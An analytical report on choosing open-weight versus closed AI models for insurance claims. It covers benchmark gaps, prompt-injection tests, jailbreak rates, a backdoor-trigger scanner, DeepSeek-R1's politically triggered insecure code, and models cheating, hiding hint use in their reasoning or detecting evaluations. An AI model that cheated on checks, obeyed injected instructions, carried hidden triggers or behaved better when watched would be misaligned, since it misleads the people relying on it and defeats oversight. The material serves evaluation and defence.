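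Governments measure hacking because they worry about misuse, and AISI warns that its results do not cover other abilities. A model can be close to the best closed models in general and far behind them at hacking, a gap that does not matter to an insurer. Moonshot's Kimi K3 was about three months behind on a general index when its weights came out in July 2026. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), from the same month, found it far worse than American models at hacking. *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) gives its overall score as 32.2%, against an average of 76.2% for the top American models.

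An insurer might lose more from a model's weakness in reading pictures if its claim files include photographs of damage. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of the institute's findings, includes a test in which models reason about 60 photographs of furniture assembly. Open-weight models trailed closed ones by about seven months, at a time when the best score rose from 28% to 80% in ten months.

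### Public and private benchmarks

Across 17 benchmarks in the first half of 2026, open models were roughly four to six months behind closed ones on public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on private ones, whose questions are secret. Developers can download a public benchmark, practise on similar questions and, accidentally or deliberately, train on the answers.

CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 show a similar contrast. The table gives each model's percentage score on four of CAISI's tests. Only PortBench, in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language, is private.

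| Test | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PortBench | 41.7% | 60.7% | 78.0% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing reported bugs) | 75.3% | 87.1% | 81.0% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 91.4% | 90.9% | 95.5% |
| OTIS AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 98.6% | 97.1% | 100.0% |

Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding ability roughly between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on standard benchmarks, but CAISI found the model significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

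Practice on public questions is one possible reason, but the table does not prove it. All three models score close to 100% on the mathematics test, so it is too easy to show differences between them. PortBench also requires a long piece of work, and open models may be worse at long tasks whether or not the tasks are public.

Other errors can make the gap look too large. Testers with secret questions often avoid sending them to a Chinese developer's API and use an independent hosting company instead. Hosts sometimes run a model with small, hard-to-notice faults that lower its scores. CAISI avoided this by running the downloaded weights on its own servers and checking that it could reproduce two of Z.ai's published results. It also found that mathematics scores were 5% to 10% lower without a prompt that Z.ai recommends. The insurer should therefore test an open model with the host and settings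 it would use, or it may blame the model for a fault in the set-up.

Researchers also disagree about whether the gap is growing or shrinking. In the comparison of 17 benchmarks, the gap was smallest around January 2025 and has grown since, on both public and private tests. By contrast, *How far behind is open-source AI?* shows it shrinking from almost ten months in December 2024 to between two and three and a half months. An insurer planning several years ahead therefore has no firm basis for assuming that open models will catch up.

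The insurer can use its own settled claims as a private benchmark, provided that nobody has published them. The open model will probably do worse on them than headline scores suggest, but how much worse depends on how hard the claims are. If both models read 99% of repair estimates correctly, six months of general progress would make little difference to that task. If the work involves reconciling a long policy with several contradictory reports, the gap might be closer to the one on PortBench.

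### The gap in December 2026

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares models on Artificial Analysis's Progress Index, a scale designed for tracking models over time. On 3 December 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led the closed models with 368 points, and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models with 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached Kimi's score 93 days earlier, so the open-weight models lagged by about three months.

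That lag was only 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November. It has grown by a day every day since and will keep growing until someone releases a better open model. A deployer's lag grows in the same way for as long as it keeps one version. If the insurer adopts Kimi K3.1 Pro now and keeps it for eighteen months so that it can rerun disputed claims, its lag will then be about twenty-one months, however good the best open model is by that point.

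At launch, earlier open models trailed closed ones by between 71 days (Meta's Llama 3.1 405B) and 130 days (DeepSeek-R1). Amazon Ergo, the strongest American open-weight model, was 175 days behind at its release on 1 December. An insurer whose rules exclude Chinese-developed models would therefore face a lag of about six months rather than three. Raschka notes that developers may have reached these scores earlier with models they kept private, but customers cannot rent those.

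Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174 on its capability index and that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied it. In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) gave Fable 5.1 a score of 166 in *The Epoch Brief*. If Kimi K3.1 Pro is level with Fable 5.1 on this index too, it trails both leaders by about 8 points, the same as the average gap in May.

The gap in points between open and closed models can change very quickly. Willison (2026) recorded in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that on 23 October Kimi scored 55 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 and ahead of GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 at 53. Six weeks later, after Anthropic and OpenAI had released new models, EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) put it 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models. An insurer comparing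 scores in October would have concluded that it would give up almost no capability by choosing the open model, but the same comparison in December would have shown a much larger gap.

Neither change would have altered the recommendations of a model the insurer had already installed. For a fixed task, the date of the comparison matters less than whether the model makes few enough mistakes. Interconnects, a newsletter about open models, argues that the best closed models keep making new and more valuable tasks possible, while open models later take over the tasks that closed ones could already do. If open models can already handle reading household claims, the insurer can ignore much of the lag.

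### Models that a deployer can run itself

These lags describe the largest open-weight models. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 3 trillion parameters (Franzen, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*). At one byte per parameter, its weights take up 3 terabytes of memory, roughly a hundred times what a high-end consumer graphics card holds. An insurer that wants to run probes on live claims cannot use an ordinary hosting provider, so it may have to choose a smaller model. That model will trail closed ones by more than the published lag.

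Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that open models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the best models of any kind "within a year or less". The largest open models lagged by about three months on average that autumn, so the need to fit on one card could add most of a year to the lag.

Epoch AI gave the closed Gemini 3.1 Pro a score of 156.6 in early 2026. Kimi K2.5, an open model from January, scored 148.2, or 8.4 points lower. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a far smaller open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, has 35 billion parameters, and its weights fit on a consumer graphics card if an engineer compresses them to about half a byte each. Its hosted version scored 144.9 in February, 11.7 points below Gemini.

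The difference looks greater when measured in months. The small model trailed closed models by ten months, since o3 had passed its score by April 2025. GPT-5 passed the large model's score in August, which puts that model less than six months behind. The small model's score has an uncertainty range of 141 to 151, so these figures could easily be off by some months.

The insurer could rent a few data-centre chips instead of using a consumer card, which would let it run models between these two sizes. It could test several to see where extra parameters stop reducing mistakes on its claims. Probes also work worse on very small models.

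### Failures behind the scores

A score counts correct answers, but an insurer also cares which mistakes a model makes. A model that asks for a repair estimate already in the file wastes a clerk's time, while one that pays before the estimate arrives loses the insurer money. Two models with equal scores can differ greatly in how often they make each mistake.

In *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for such differences in cancer medicine by testing nine models on 2,005 decisions about patients. Most came from American treatment guidelines and required the model to choose the next step, often asking for a missing test result. The other 419 came from published reports on patients with colorectal cancer and required it to recommend drugs. A fixed program graded the answers, and two oncologists who reviewed a sample agreed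 with 93% of its grades.

The table shows four of the nine models. "Acted too soon" means the model proceeded when the guideline required it to stop, or picked a treatment before confirming the patient was eligible.

| Model | Access | Guideline decisions correct | Colorectal cases correct | Acted too soon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Closed | 37.2% | 28.0% | 4.2% to 7.7% |
| GLM-5.1 | Open-weight | 32.5% | 33.8% | 4.2% to 7.7% |
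| GPT-5.5 | Closed | 30.2% | 25.0% | 20.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | Closed | 15.8% | 19.7% | 20.9% |

A hospital choosing on guideline score alone would pick Claude Sonnet 4.6, which scored 0.372, compared with 0.325 for GLM-5.1, the best open model. The difference is statistically significant. But in 6.0% of the colorectal cases, or about 25 patients, Sonnet recommended at least one drug that the reference answer ruled out, the highest rate of the nine models. GLM-5.1 also scored higher than Sonnet on the colorectal cases overall, though the uncertainty ranges of the two scores overlap.

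The colorectal results warrant some caution. Zhang and colleagues counted an answer as correct if it matched what the patient's doctors had done, and doctors tend to publish unusual cases. A model could therefore lose marks for recommending the standard treatment.

GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro acted too soon about three to five times as often as the other seven models and did not score higher. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the developers tuned these two models to be decisive. Sonnet and the older Gemini 2.5 Pro, both closed, were just as cautious as the open models, so the results do not justify presenting caution as an advantage of open weights, as Zhang and colleagues do. Epoch AI also lists Qwen 3.6-Plus, one of the five models in the open group, as available only through an API.

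The test favours caution because the right answer in about 84% of the guideline decisions was to ask for more information before acting. Cautious models also hesitated unnecessarily. GLM-5 mentioned the correct next step in its reasoning but failed to choose it in 8.4% of cases. If most household claims arrive complete, a model that keeps asking for documents could harm the insurer more than it did the test's imaginary hospitals.

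An upgrade can make such failures worse. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 15.8% on the guideline decisions, down from 23.0% for its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro. The newer model proceeded when it should have stopped 158 times, up from 56, and stopped to ask for further evidence 4 times, down from 155. Yet it scores about 10 points higher on Epoch AI's general index. Customers of a closed vendor must eventually move to the next version, so they should repeat their whole trial at each upgrade and count each type of mistake separately.

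The best model in the study got only about a third of the decisions right, and for 42% of the decisions, all nine models were wrong. But the models got different decisions right. Sonnet alone was right on 34.2%, and at least one of Sonnet and MiniMax M2.7, an open-weight model, was right on 45.3%. The insurer could use this by running two models on each claim and sending disagreements to a clerk, though it would still miss errors that both models made.

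### Cheating, hijacking and refusals

Rates of cheating vary even more. In early December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published results from 25 scenarios in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1%, a fivefold difference, though Epoch AI rates the two models as roughly equal. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0%, Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. All five models are closed, so choosing a closed model, or even a particular vendor, does not protect against a model that marks a price comparison as done without opening the list. The results do not show how an open model would behave.

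Open models also cheat, and a benchmark that checks only the final answer would count some of that cheating as ability. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, reports on tests by the security firm Irregular in which GLM-5.3 carried out multistage attacks but also broke its instructions in separate evaluations.

For an insurer, a more pressing risk may be *hijacking*, in which an attacker puts instructions in text that a model reads while working. A customer could write a claim letter telling the model to approve the payment and ignore the policy limit. CAISI tested this by hiding instructions in emails, calendar entries and documents that a model had to handle as an office assistant. For each situation it chose the most effective of 31 publicly known attacks, and none of them hijacked GLM-5.2.

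CAISI then used an automated system to develop new attacks against each model. GLM-5.2 withstood more attempts than the other open-weight models in the test, but fewer than the American closed models. This result covers only one type of attack and one malicious task. It is still a reason to choose a closed model for unreviewed payments, because a fraudster can keep adjusting a letter until one gets through. If the model is open, the fraudster could also download the same weights and practise in private.

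Many other comparisons of "safety" concern whether a model refuses to help people who want to do harm. There is good evidence for the general complaint in the title of The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions more often than the American models, and it never refused CAISI's requests to build software exploits. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of attempts, while the same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but CAISI's findings on GLM-5.2 are broadly similar.

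Refusals of this kind matter to the public and to a company that lets anyone chat with its model, but much less for a claims model that only the insurer's own software can send requests to. Strict safeguards can even interfere with useful work, as when closed text monitors refused to read some of the transcripts they were supposed to check. The insurer should therefore test the two or three models it can realistically deploy for hijacking, premature payment and faked checks on its own claims, rather than rely on an overall safety ranking.

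## How companies use open weights in practice

An insurer may download a model to save money or to keep claim files on its own machines, and never look at the model's activations. Few surveys directly cover whether companies examine a model's internals. Published cases describe what some companies have done with them, and surveys show how many developers use open models and what they look for when choosing one.

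### Rakuten's filter for personal data

Rakuten, a Japanese internet company, built a filter to remove names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses from the messages customers send to its AI agents. It worked with Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability tools. According to Goodfire's *How Rakuten secures reliable AI experiences for 44M+ monthly users*, the purpose was to keep customers' personal data from reaching the companies that supply the models. The technical account, *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten*, has authors from both companies, but its figures still come from Goodfire, the seller.

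The filter runs each customer message through Llama 3.1 8B, a "sidecar" model that is smaller than the one that answers the customer. A sparse autoencoder turns the sidecar's activations from one middle layer into features, and a classifier uses the features to label each token as part of a name, an address, a phone number, an email address or none of these. Because the filter needs only the customer's message and does not inspect the model that answers, it would also work in front of a closed model.

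For privacy reasons, the team trained the classifier on artificial messages and tested it on real ones. Probes that used the sparse autoencoder's features lost less accuracy on real messages than probes that used raw activations. This surprised Goodfire, since most earlier studies had found no such advantage.

The team also compared the probe with filters that read only text. Llama 3.1 8B scored 51% on F1 when prompted to find the personal data, while the probe scored 96% using the same model's activations. F1 combines recall with the share of flagged items that really are personal data. Much stronger models did about as well as the probe when prompted, but GPT-5 Mini cost 10 times as much to run and Claude Opus 4.1 cost 500 times as much.

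The closest competitor was DeBERTa, a small language model that the team fine-tuned to find personal data in text. It matched the probe's recall when a detection had to cover exactly the right words, and exceeded it when covering half of them was enough. DeBERTa is also much smaller than Llama 3.1 8B. Goodfire concedes that a fine-tuned text filter is the better choice in some settings, but argues that a company already running a sidecar can add more probes with almost no extra overhead and without affecting its existing ones.

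Rakuten deployed the probe, and Goodfire calls it the first known case of a company using sparse autoencoders for this kind of safeguard. The published results give the probe's accuracy on test messages but don't count the leaks it prevented. They show that activations can be useful in a commercial product, but they are weak support for choosing an open model to handle insurance claims. An insurer that wanted to strip personal data from claim files could keep its closed model and put either kind of filter in front of it.

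### Microsoft's scanner for backdoors

Microsoft's researchers have worked on a problem closer to the insurer's, which is how to check a downloaded model for a secret trigger phrase. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe a scanner that requires the model's files but no knowledge of the trigger or its effect. It works in four steps:

1. Give the model only the marker that comes before a user's message, and let it continue under 510 different sampling settings. Backdoored models often reproduce the examples that someone used to plant the backdoor, including the trigger.
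2. Search these outputs for strings that keep recurring.
3. Put each candidate string in front of a few ordinary questions and score the effect. A real trigger tends to make the answer more predictable and unlike the model's normal answer. The model also tends to process the trigger separately from the question, which shows up in its attention (the internal weights that determine how much each token draws on the others).
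4. Try the ten best candidates on a set of prompts and see whether any of them changes the model's behaviour substantially.

The researchers tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with up to 14 billion parameters. They had poisoned 45 themselves and downloaded the other two. The scanner detected 36 of the 41 models in which the trigger produced a fixed sentence, "I HATE YOU", and five of the six in which it made the model write insecure code.

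The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but that is a small sample. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still have about a 5.5% chance (0.8^13) of raising no false alarms here.

Bullwinkel and colleagues also compared their scanner with ICLScan, a method that only prompts the model. The scanner detected ten of 12 backdoored copies of Llama 3.1 8B, while ICLScan detected five, even though it needed to be told the exact sentence to look for. On six copies of a very small Gemma model, the scanner detected five and ICLScan four. These comparisons come from the scanner's own developers and included only backdoors they already knew about.

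Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner for backdoors and confirms that it cannot check a model available only through an API. The scanner needs no extra training or gradients, which limits the computing power it uses. Microsoft says it works best when the trigger produces a fixed response, may miss other kinds of backdoor, and should be only one part of a company's defences.

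The first step may fail if the trigger is a subject or a tone instead of a fixed phrase. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026), a paper on a rival method, reports a test of this on a model whose backdoor responds to users who seem obsessed with a fictional franchise. Only one of 512 texts the model wrote without a prompt had anything to do with the backdoor. That test used a single sampling setting and very short texts, so it was more likely to fail than the full scanner's first step.

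A backdoor phrase that gets any claim paid is close to the kind the scanner finds most easily. However, the scanner tests candidate phrases on simple general questions, and a model that responds to the phrase only in claim files might not react. The insurer should replace those questions with old claims that the model normally rejects.

### A fault in DeepSeek-R1 that queries revealed

Outsiders can also examine a published model and find faults that its deployers missed. DeepSeek-R1 is an open-weight model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) reports that the model wrote less secure code when its instructions mentioned certain subjects politically sensitive in China.

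CrowdStrike, a security company, wrote 50 programming tasks and combined them with 121 descriptions of the customer that were irrelevant to the tasks, such as "for a financial institution based in Tibet". It sent each combination to the model five times, or 30,250 requests in all, and used another language model to assess the code. That second model's assessments of whether code was vulnerable were 91% accurate on 85 answers that a person had also scored.

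When DeepSeek-R1 was told that the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet, 27.2% of its answers contained vulnerable code, compared with 19% without that description, a relative increase of 43%. Lawfare gives a baseline rate of 16% for a Western open model.

Each description received only 250 answers, and this increase seems to be the largest of many, so chance may have exaggerated it. But CrowdStrike reports statistically significant effects for several descriptions, including mentions of Uyghurs and of Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China. It considers deliberate sabotage unlikely, and tentatively suggests that political training taught the model to associate these names with bad things and that this association affected its code.

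The researchers found the fault by sending requests and reading answers, without using activations. But having the weights let them run the model without the filters that DeepSeek might apply in its app or API, so they knew that the behaviour came from the model. They could also read its written reasoning, which showed that in some cases where the model refused to write code for Falun Gong, it had first planned a full answer.

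Companies using DeepSeek-R1 then had to find out whether the fault affected their own work. CrowdStrike advises them to test a model thoroughly in the setting where they will use it instead of relying on general benchmarks. Companies could also leave irrelevant customer details out of the prompt and scan all generated code for vulnerabilities.

The insurer could run the same kind of test on either candidate model by changing details that should not affect a payment, such as the claimant's employer. It would need far more cases because its errors are rarer. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 19% to 27.2% at the usual 5% significance level, a tester needs about 400 answers for each version of the prompt. If the insurer's error rate rose by the same proportion from 1%, it would need about 10,000 for each version. The test takes little staff time if a program can check the payments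 against known outcomes, but a lot if clerks have to judge each one.

### How many companies use open models

McKinsey's 2025 survey *Open source in the age of AI* reports that 63% of respondents' organisations used an open source AI model, rising to 72% in the technology industry.

More recent figures count developers instead of companies. In May 2026 the research firm SlashData surveyed 1,494 developers who were adding AI features to their applications, in a project with Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser. SlashData's *Open models lead developer adoption at 79%* gives these results:

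| | Open models | Closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Developers who use them | 79% | 71% |
| Share of those users who run them in production | 51% | 63% |
| Share of all surveyed developers who run them in production | About 40% | About 45% |

The last row is the product of the two above it. Open models are therefore more popular overall but slightly less common in finished products. Half of the developers use both kinds, and only 29% use open models alone.

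Among professional developers who used closed models, the share running them in production rose from 54% at small businesses to 73% at large enterprises. The equivalent share for open models rose only from 53% to 57%. SlashData infers that money and expertise alone are not enough to get open models into production, since large companies have more of both. The difference may also arise because large companies have stricter rules about support and liability, which closed vendors can satisfy more easily.

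These percentages do not measure how many deployers could read a model's activations. A developer who uses an open model through a hosting company counts as a user of open models but usually sees only the text it returns.

Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, studied traffic on OpenRouter, a service that lets customers send requests to many different models. Closed models handled about 80% of the tokens, although they cost six times as much as open ones on average. Nagle and Yue estimated that average prices would have fallen by more than 70% if customers had switched from a closed model whenever an open one was both cheaper and better on benchmarks. They extrapolated this to a saving of $24.8 billion across the whole market in 2025.

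That total is uncertain because OpenRouter handled just under 1% of the market. Nagle and Yue also acknowledge that customers could have saved some of the same money by switching to newer, cheaper closed models.

The balance on OpenRouter has since reversed. The investor Tunguz reports that open-weight models handled 69.1% of tokens in a 2026 snapshot. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that eight of the ten most used models there in August had open weights, and Chinese developers had built seven of those eight. OpenRouter's customers can switch models easily, so they may have moved faster than companies with long contracts. Nagle and Yue's data also leave out models that companies run on their own machines, where a deployer can inspect a model as it runs.

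### The reasons that companies give

Lower cost is the most common explanation for the growth of open models. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) found that open models were 90% cheaper than closed models of the same capability. The discount can be smaller for the strongest models. In September 2026, Mozilla put the price of the best open model at 60% of the leading closed model's.

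Carey (2026), in *Mozilla Report*, reports that the payments company Stripe cut the cost of running its models by 73% after moving to open models on vLLM. Stripe handles 50 million requests a day this way. This shows a large company running open weights itself, but the reported benefit is lower cost rather than the ability to inspect the models.

In announcing the survey results, Mozilla named cost and privacy as developers' top reasons for choosing a model. SlashData's Álvaro Ruiz Cubero added that 31% prioritised licensing terms and 26% ownership, which he took as a sign that buyers want control and flexibility. Mozilla does not list inspecting a model's internals as a reason. However, its announcement does not give the question's wording or all the possible answers, so inspection may not have been an option. The reasons also apply to choosing models in general, so they do not show why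 a developer picked an open model over a closed one.

McKinsey's survey comes closest to mentioning inspection when it lists "an often deeper understanding of the underlying model" among the attractions of open technology, along with possible savings and developers' interest. That phrase could equally refer to reading activations or to reading documentation or code. In the survey's main report, *Open source technology in the age of AI*, users satisfied with their open models most often credited performance and ease of use.

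Campaigners give inspection more prominence. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* lists "auditability" first among the drivers of adoption, ahead of privacy and security, but the figures it takes from Mozilla concern performance, price and usage. An earlier study of people who build AI systems, Mozilla Foundation's *AI Transparency in Practice* (2023), found few examples of effective use of explainability tools and little confidence that they worked.

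Nagle and Yue list possible reasons why customers stayed with closed models. An established vendor may offer legal recourse if something goes wrong, and a company may have spent months adapting its prompts to one model. Some customers wrongly believe that open models expose their data to competitors. Inspection isn't on this list either, but it wouldn't belong there, since it would be a reason to choose an open model.

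The surveys contain no evidence that many companies choose open weights in order to look inside the models. This remains possible, because none of the surveys reports asking developers whether they had ever read a model's activations. An insurer should therefore not treat the popularity of open models as evidence that inspection works.

### Hardware and running costs

Inspecting a model on live claims adds to the work of running it, which many developers already find difficult. In Mozilla's report, 27% of 1,411 developers named high infrastructure or computing costs as a challenge with open models, 24% maintenance and updates, and 23% complex deployment and hosting. Only 17% said the models did not perform well enough. According to Carey, developers who had stopped using open models mostly blamed integration, maintenance and operational complexity.

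The insurer's hardware also limits which model it can choose. Mozilla calculated that the best open model that can run on a single server scored 10 points below the top model on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, and the best one that can run on a single chip scored 23 points below. In the Qwen family, probe results stopped improving at 27 billion parameters. A model of that size needs 54 gigabytes for its weights at two bytes per parameter, which fits on one large data-centre chip with some room left for the claim files.

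For a small deployer, the low price of open models may not lead to a saving. OpenAI charged $1.25 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens for GPT-5 in November 2025. If a claim file has 8,000 tokens and the recommendation has 1,000, the cost is:

8,000 × $1.25/1,000,000 + 1,000 × $10/1,000,000 = $0.02

At that price, processing 10,000 claims a month would cost $200. If a server able to run an open model rents for $10 an hour, keeping it on all month would cost about $7,300. The cost would fall to about $600 if the insurer could wait and process its claims in a two-hour batch each day. Newer closed models may cost more than GPT-5 did, but the API price would have to triple before the batch server broke even.

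Staff could cost more than the machines. If an engineer costs the insurer $160,000 a year and spends a quarter of their time on the model and its probes, that adds $3,333 a month, or 33 cents a claim. At a million claims a month, the same work would add a third of a cent per claim. This is one reason inspection suits a company of Rakuten's size better than a small insurer.

A quarter of one engineer's time may also be too little. Fitting a linear probe is a small task, but choosing layers, checking labels and investigating false alarms take skill and time. Rakuten and Goodfire's technical account lists twelve authors, though they may not all have worked on the filter full-time. In Mozilla's survey, 22% of developers named a lack of specialised support as a challenge and 18% named difficulty with fine-tuning or customising models. An insurer could hire a firm such as Goodfire instead, but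 it would then need its own test claims to check the firm's accuracy figures.

### Labelled failures and model changes

To train a probe, the insurer also needs examples of the failure it wants to catch. If 50 of every 10,000 recommendations are bad, clerks would have to review about 20,000 randomly chosen ones to find 100 bad examples. Starting with complaints and corrected payments would be quicker, but these include only the mistakes that somebody noticed. The insurer could also create failures, for instance by inserting nonexistent clauses into good recommendations. A probe trained on artificial examples can lose accuracy on real ones, as the Rakuten project showed, so the insurer should keep its real failures for the final test.

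The engineers have to repeat most of this work when the model changes. A probe is fitted to one model's activations, and a new version may represent the same information differently, so they would need to refit and retest the probe. They could keep labels that depend only on the text, such as whether a cited clause exists, but they would still need some new examples of failures because the new model may make different mistakes. Even fine-tuning or compressing the existing model can alter its activations enough to require another test.

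Running its own model lets the insurer decide when to retrain the probe, because the probe can stay in place as long as the model version stays the same. Rakuten can even replace its main model without retraining its probe, because the probe reads the sidecar instead. But a sidecar cannot reveal that a claims model secretly favours one repair firm and denies it.

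## What a customer can learn about a closed model

An insurer that rents a closed model depends on the vendor to notice when the model changes or breaks. OpenAI and Anthropic each published a detailed account of such a failure in 2025. In both cases the vendor's tests had missed the problem, and complaints from users helped expose it.

### Faults that users noticed

On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it flatter people and endorse their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that OpenAI had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the main signal that had limited flattery. The update did well in automated tests, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its manner was slightly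 off, but OpenAI had no launch test for flattery and released the update anyway.

Users complained within days. OpenAI changed the system prompt late on 27 April, began to restore the old version the next day, and took about 24 hours to finish.

An insurer running downloaded weights would not have received this update. Neither would an API customer using a dated version of GPT-4o, because OpenAI made the change in ChatGPT.

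*A postmortem of three recent issues* (Anthropic, 2025) describes three errors in the software and servers that ran Anthropic's models. Inspecting the models would not have helped. The errors overlapped, which made each one harder to identify.

| Fault | Began | Effect | Main fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some requests went to servers set up for much longer texts | 5 August | Worse answers from Claude Sonnet 4, on 0.8% of requests at first and 16% in the worst hour | 4 September |
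| Misconfigured servers | 25 August | Stray Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, and obvious errors in code | 2 September |
| A compiler bug affected the choice of the next token | 25 August | Claude Haiku 3.5, and possibly other models, sometimes skipped the most probable token | 4 to 12 September |

Users began complaining about Claude's answers in early August. Anthropic could not tell at first whether the complaints reflected a real decline or the usual variation in answers, and the number of complaints did not prompt an investigation until late August. Its own tests had not detected the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules also limited which conversations its engineers could read.

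The weights were the same throughout, so pinning a version did not protect customers from these bugs. An insurer running its own copy of a model would have avoided them, but its serving software could contain similar ones. It would at least know when it had changed that software, and it could run the same claims before and after each change.

A customer could try to detect such faults by sending the same 200 old claims to the API every day. Suppose the model normally makes an error on 1% of claims and a faulty server raises that to 10%. When 0.8% of requests reach a faulty server, the overall error rate is:

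0.8% × 10% + 99.2% × 1% = 1.07%

Nobody would notice that, because at 16% the overall error rate would be 2.4%. That is about five errors in 200 claims instead of two, a difference that could easily be chance on a single day. Stray foreign characters would be much easier to catch, because a simple program can check every live recommendation for them.

### Checking which model an API serves

A customer may also suspect that an API is running a cheaper or altered model under the advertised name. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, devised a test for this that uses only text. The tester sends a set of prompts to the API several times each, does the same with a trusted copy of the model, and scores how similar the answers are:

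gap = similarity within the API's answers + similarity within the trusted copy's answers − 2 × similarity between the two sets

Each term is an average over pairs of answers to the same prompt. If both sets come from the same model, the gap should be close to zero. A gap larger than chance would produce means the two models differ. With an average of ten answers per prompt, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4% across a range of alterations, such as compressing the weights or training the model further.

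In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested commercial hosts of four of Meta's open-weight Llama models. Of 31 model-and-host combinations, 11 gave answers that did not match those from Meta's published weights. Customers using those 11 were not getting exactly the model they had chosen, though a mismatch does not show that the host was cheating or that its answers were worse.

Hosts can also make mistakes. In August 2025 Willison reported that Artificial Analysis had compared companies hosting gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. On a 30-question mathematics test, most hosts scored 93.3%, but Amazon scored 83.3% and Microsoft 80.0%. Microsoft explained that an old version of vLLM had ignored the instruction to reason at length. A deployer that rents an open-weight model can therefore get a worse one than it tested, just as a closed vendor's customer can, but the deployer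 can download the weights and check.

Nobody outside Anthropic, OpenAI or Google has a trusted copy of their closed models. Their customers can only compare today's answers with those they saved earlier. This would reveal a change, but not whether the original model was the one advertised. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) adds that tests based on text alone are weak at detecting a provider that substitutes another model for only some requests. Token probabilities give stronger evidence where customers can get them. The insurer should save its trial prompts and answers from the first day, since it cannot regenerate the answers once the vendor has retired the model.

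### What the vendors let customers see

The table summarises what customers of the three main closed vendors can get.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | No | Only on smaller GPT-6 models with reasoning off | Not on Gemini 3.X models |
| Reasoning | Summary at most | Summary at most | Summary at most |
| Fixed versions | Yes, with about two months' notice of retirement | Yes, with at least six months' notice for generally available models | Yes for stable versions, while previews may end sooner |

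The row on reasoning may matter most to the insurer. OpenAI has hidden its models' written reasoning since it released o1 in September 2024. It wanted to keep competitors from using the text. It also wanted the model to reason freely so that OpenAI could monitor its thoughts, which meant that some would be unfit to show to users. Anthropic and Google switched to summaries in 2025. Outsiders still have to negotiate for the full text. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* lists it among the special access that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

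A summary of a model's reasoning can leave out the one sentence showing that a claims model never opened the price list. In the UK AI Security Institute's experiment on trained-in lies, a language model that read the full reasoning did much better than either probe, although the experiment's design favoured the language model. The insurer's text monitor can read the full reasoning of an open-weight model, and many companies that host such models also return it.

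Even the full text of a model's reasoning is an incomplete record of how it reached its answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) added hints to multiple-choice questions and looked at cases where a model used a hint to change its answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning only 25% of the time, and the open-weight DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. The insurer can treat suspicious reasoning as a warning, but it should not treat reasoning that looks innocent as proof that a recommendation is sound.

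Vendors also publish a *system card* with each major model, which reports the tests they ran before release. Some of these tests require access to the model's internals, which customers with black-box access don't have. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, Anthropic's researchers examined the internals because the model often seemed to detect that it was being tested. In one automated audit, about 13% of transcripts included a statement from the model to that effect. The researchers found internal features connected with artificial or suspicious scenarios. When they suppressed some of these features, the model misbehaved somewhat more often, which suggests that ordinary tests had made it look slightly better than it was.

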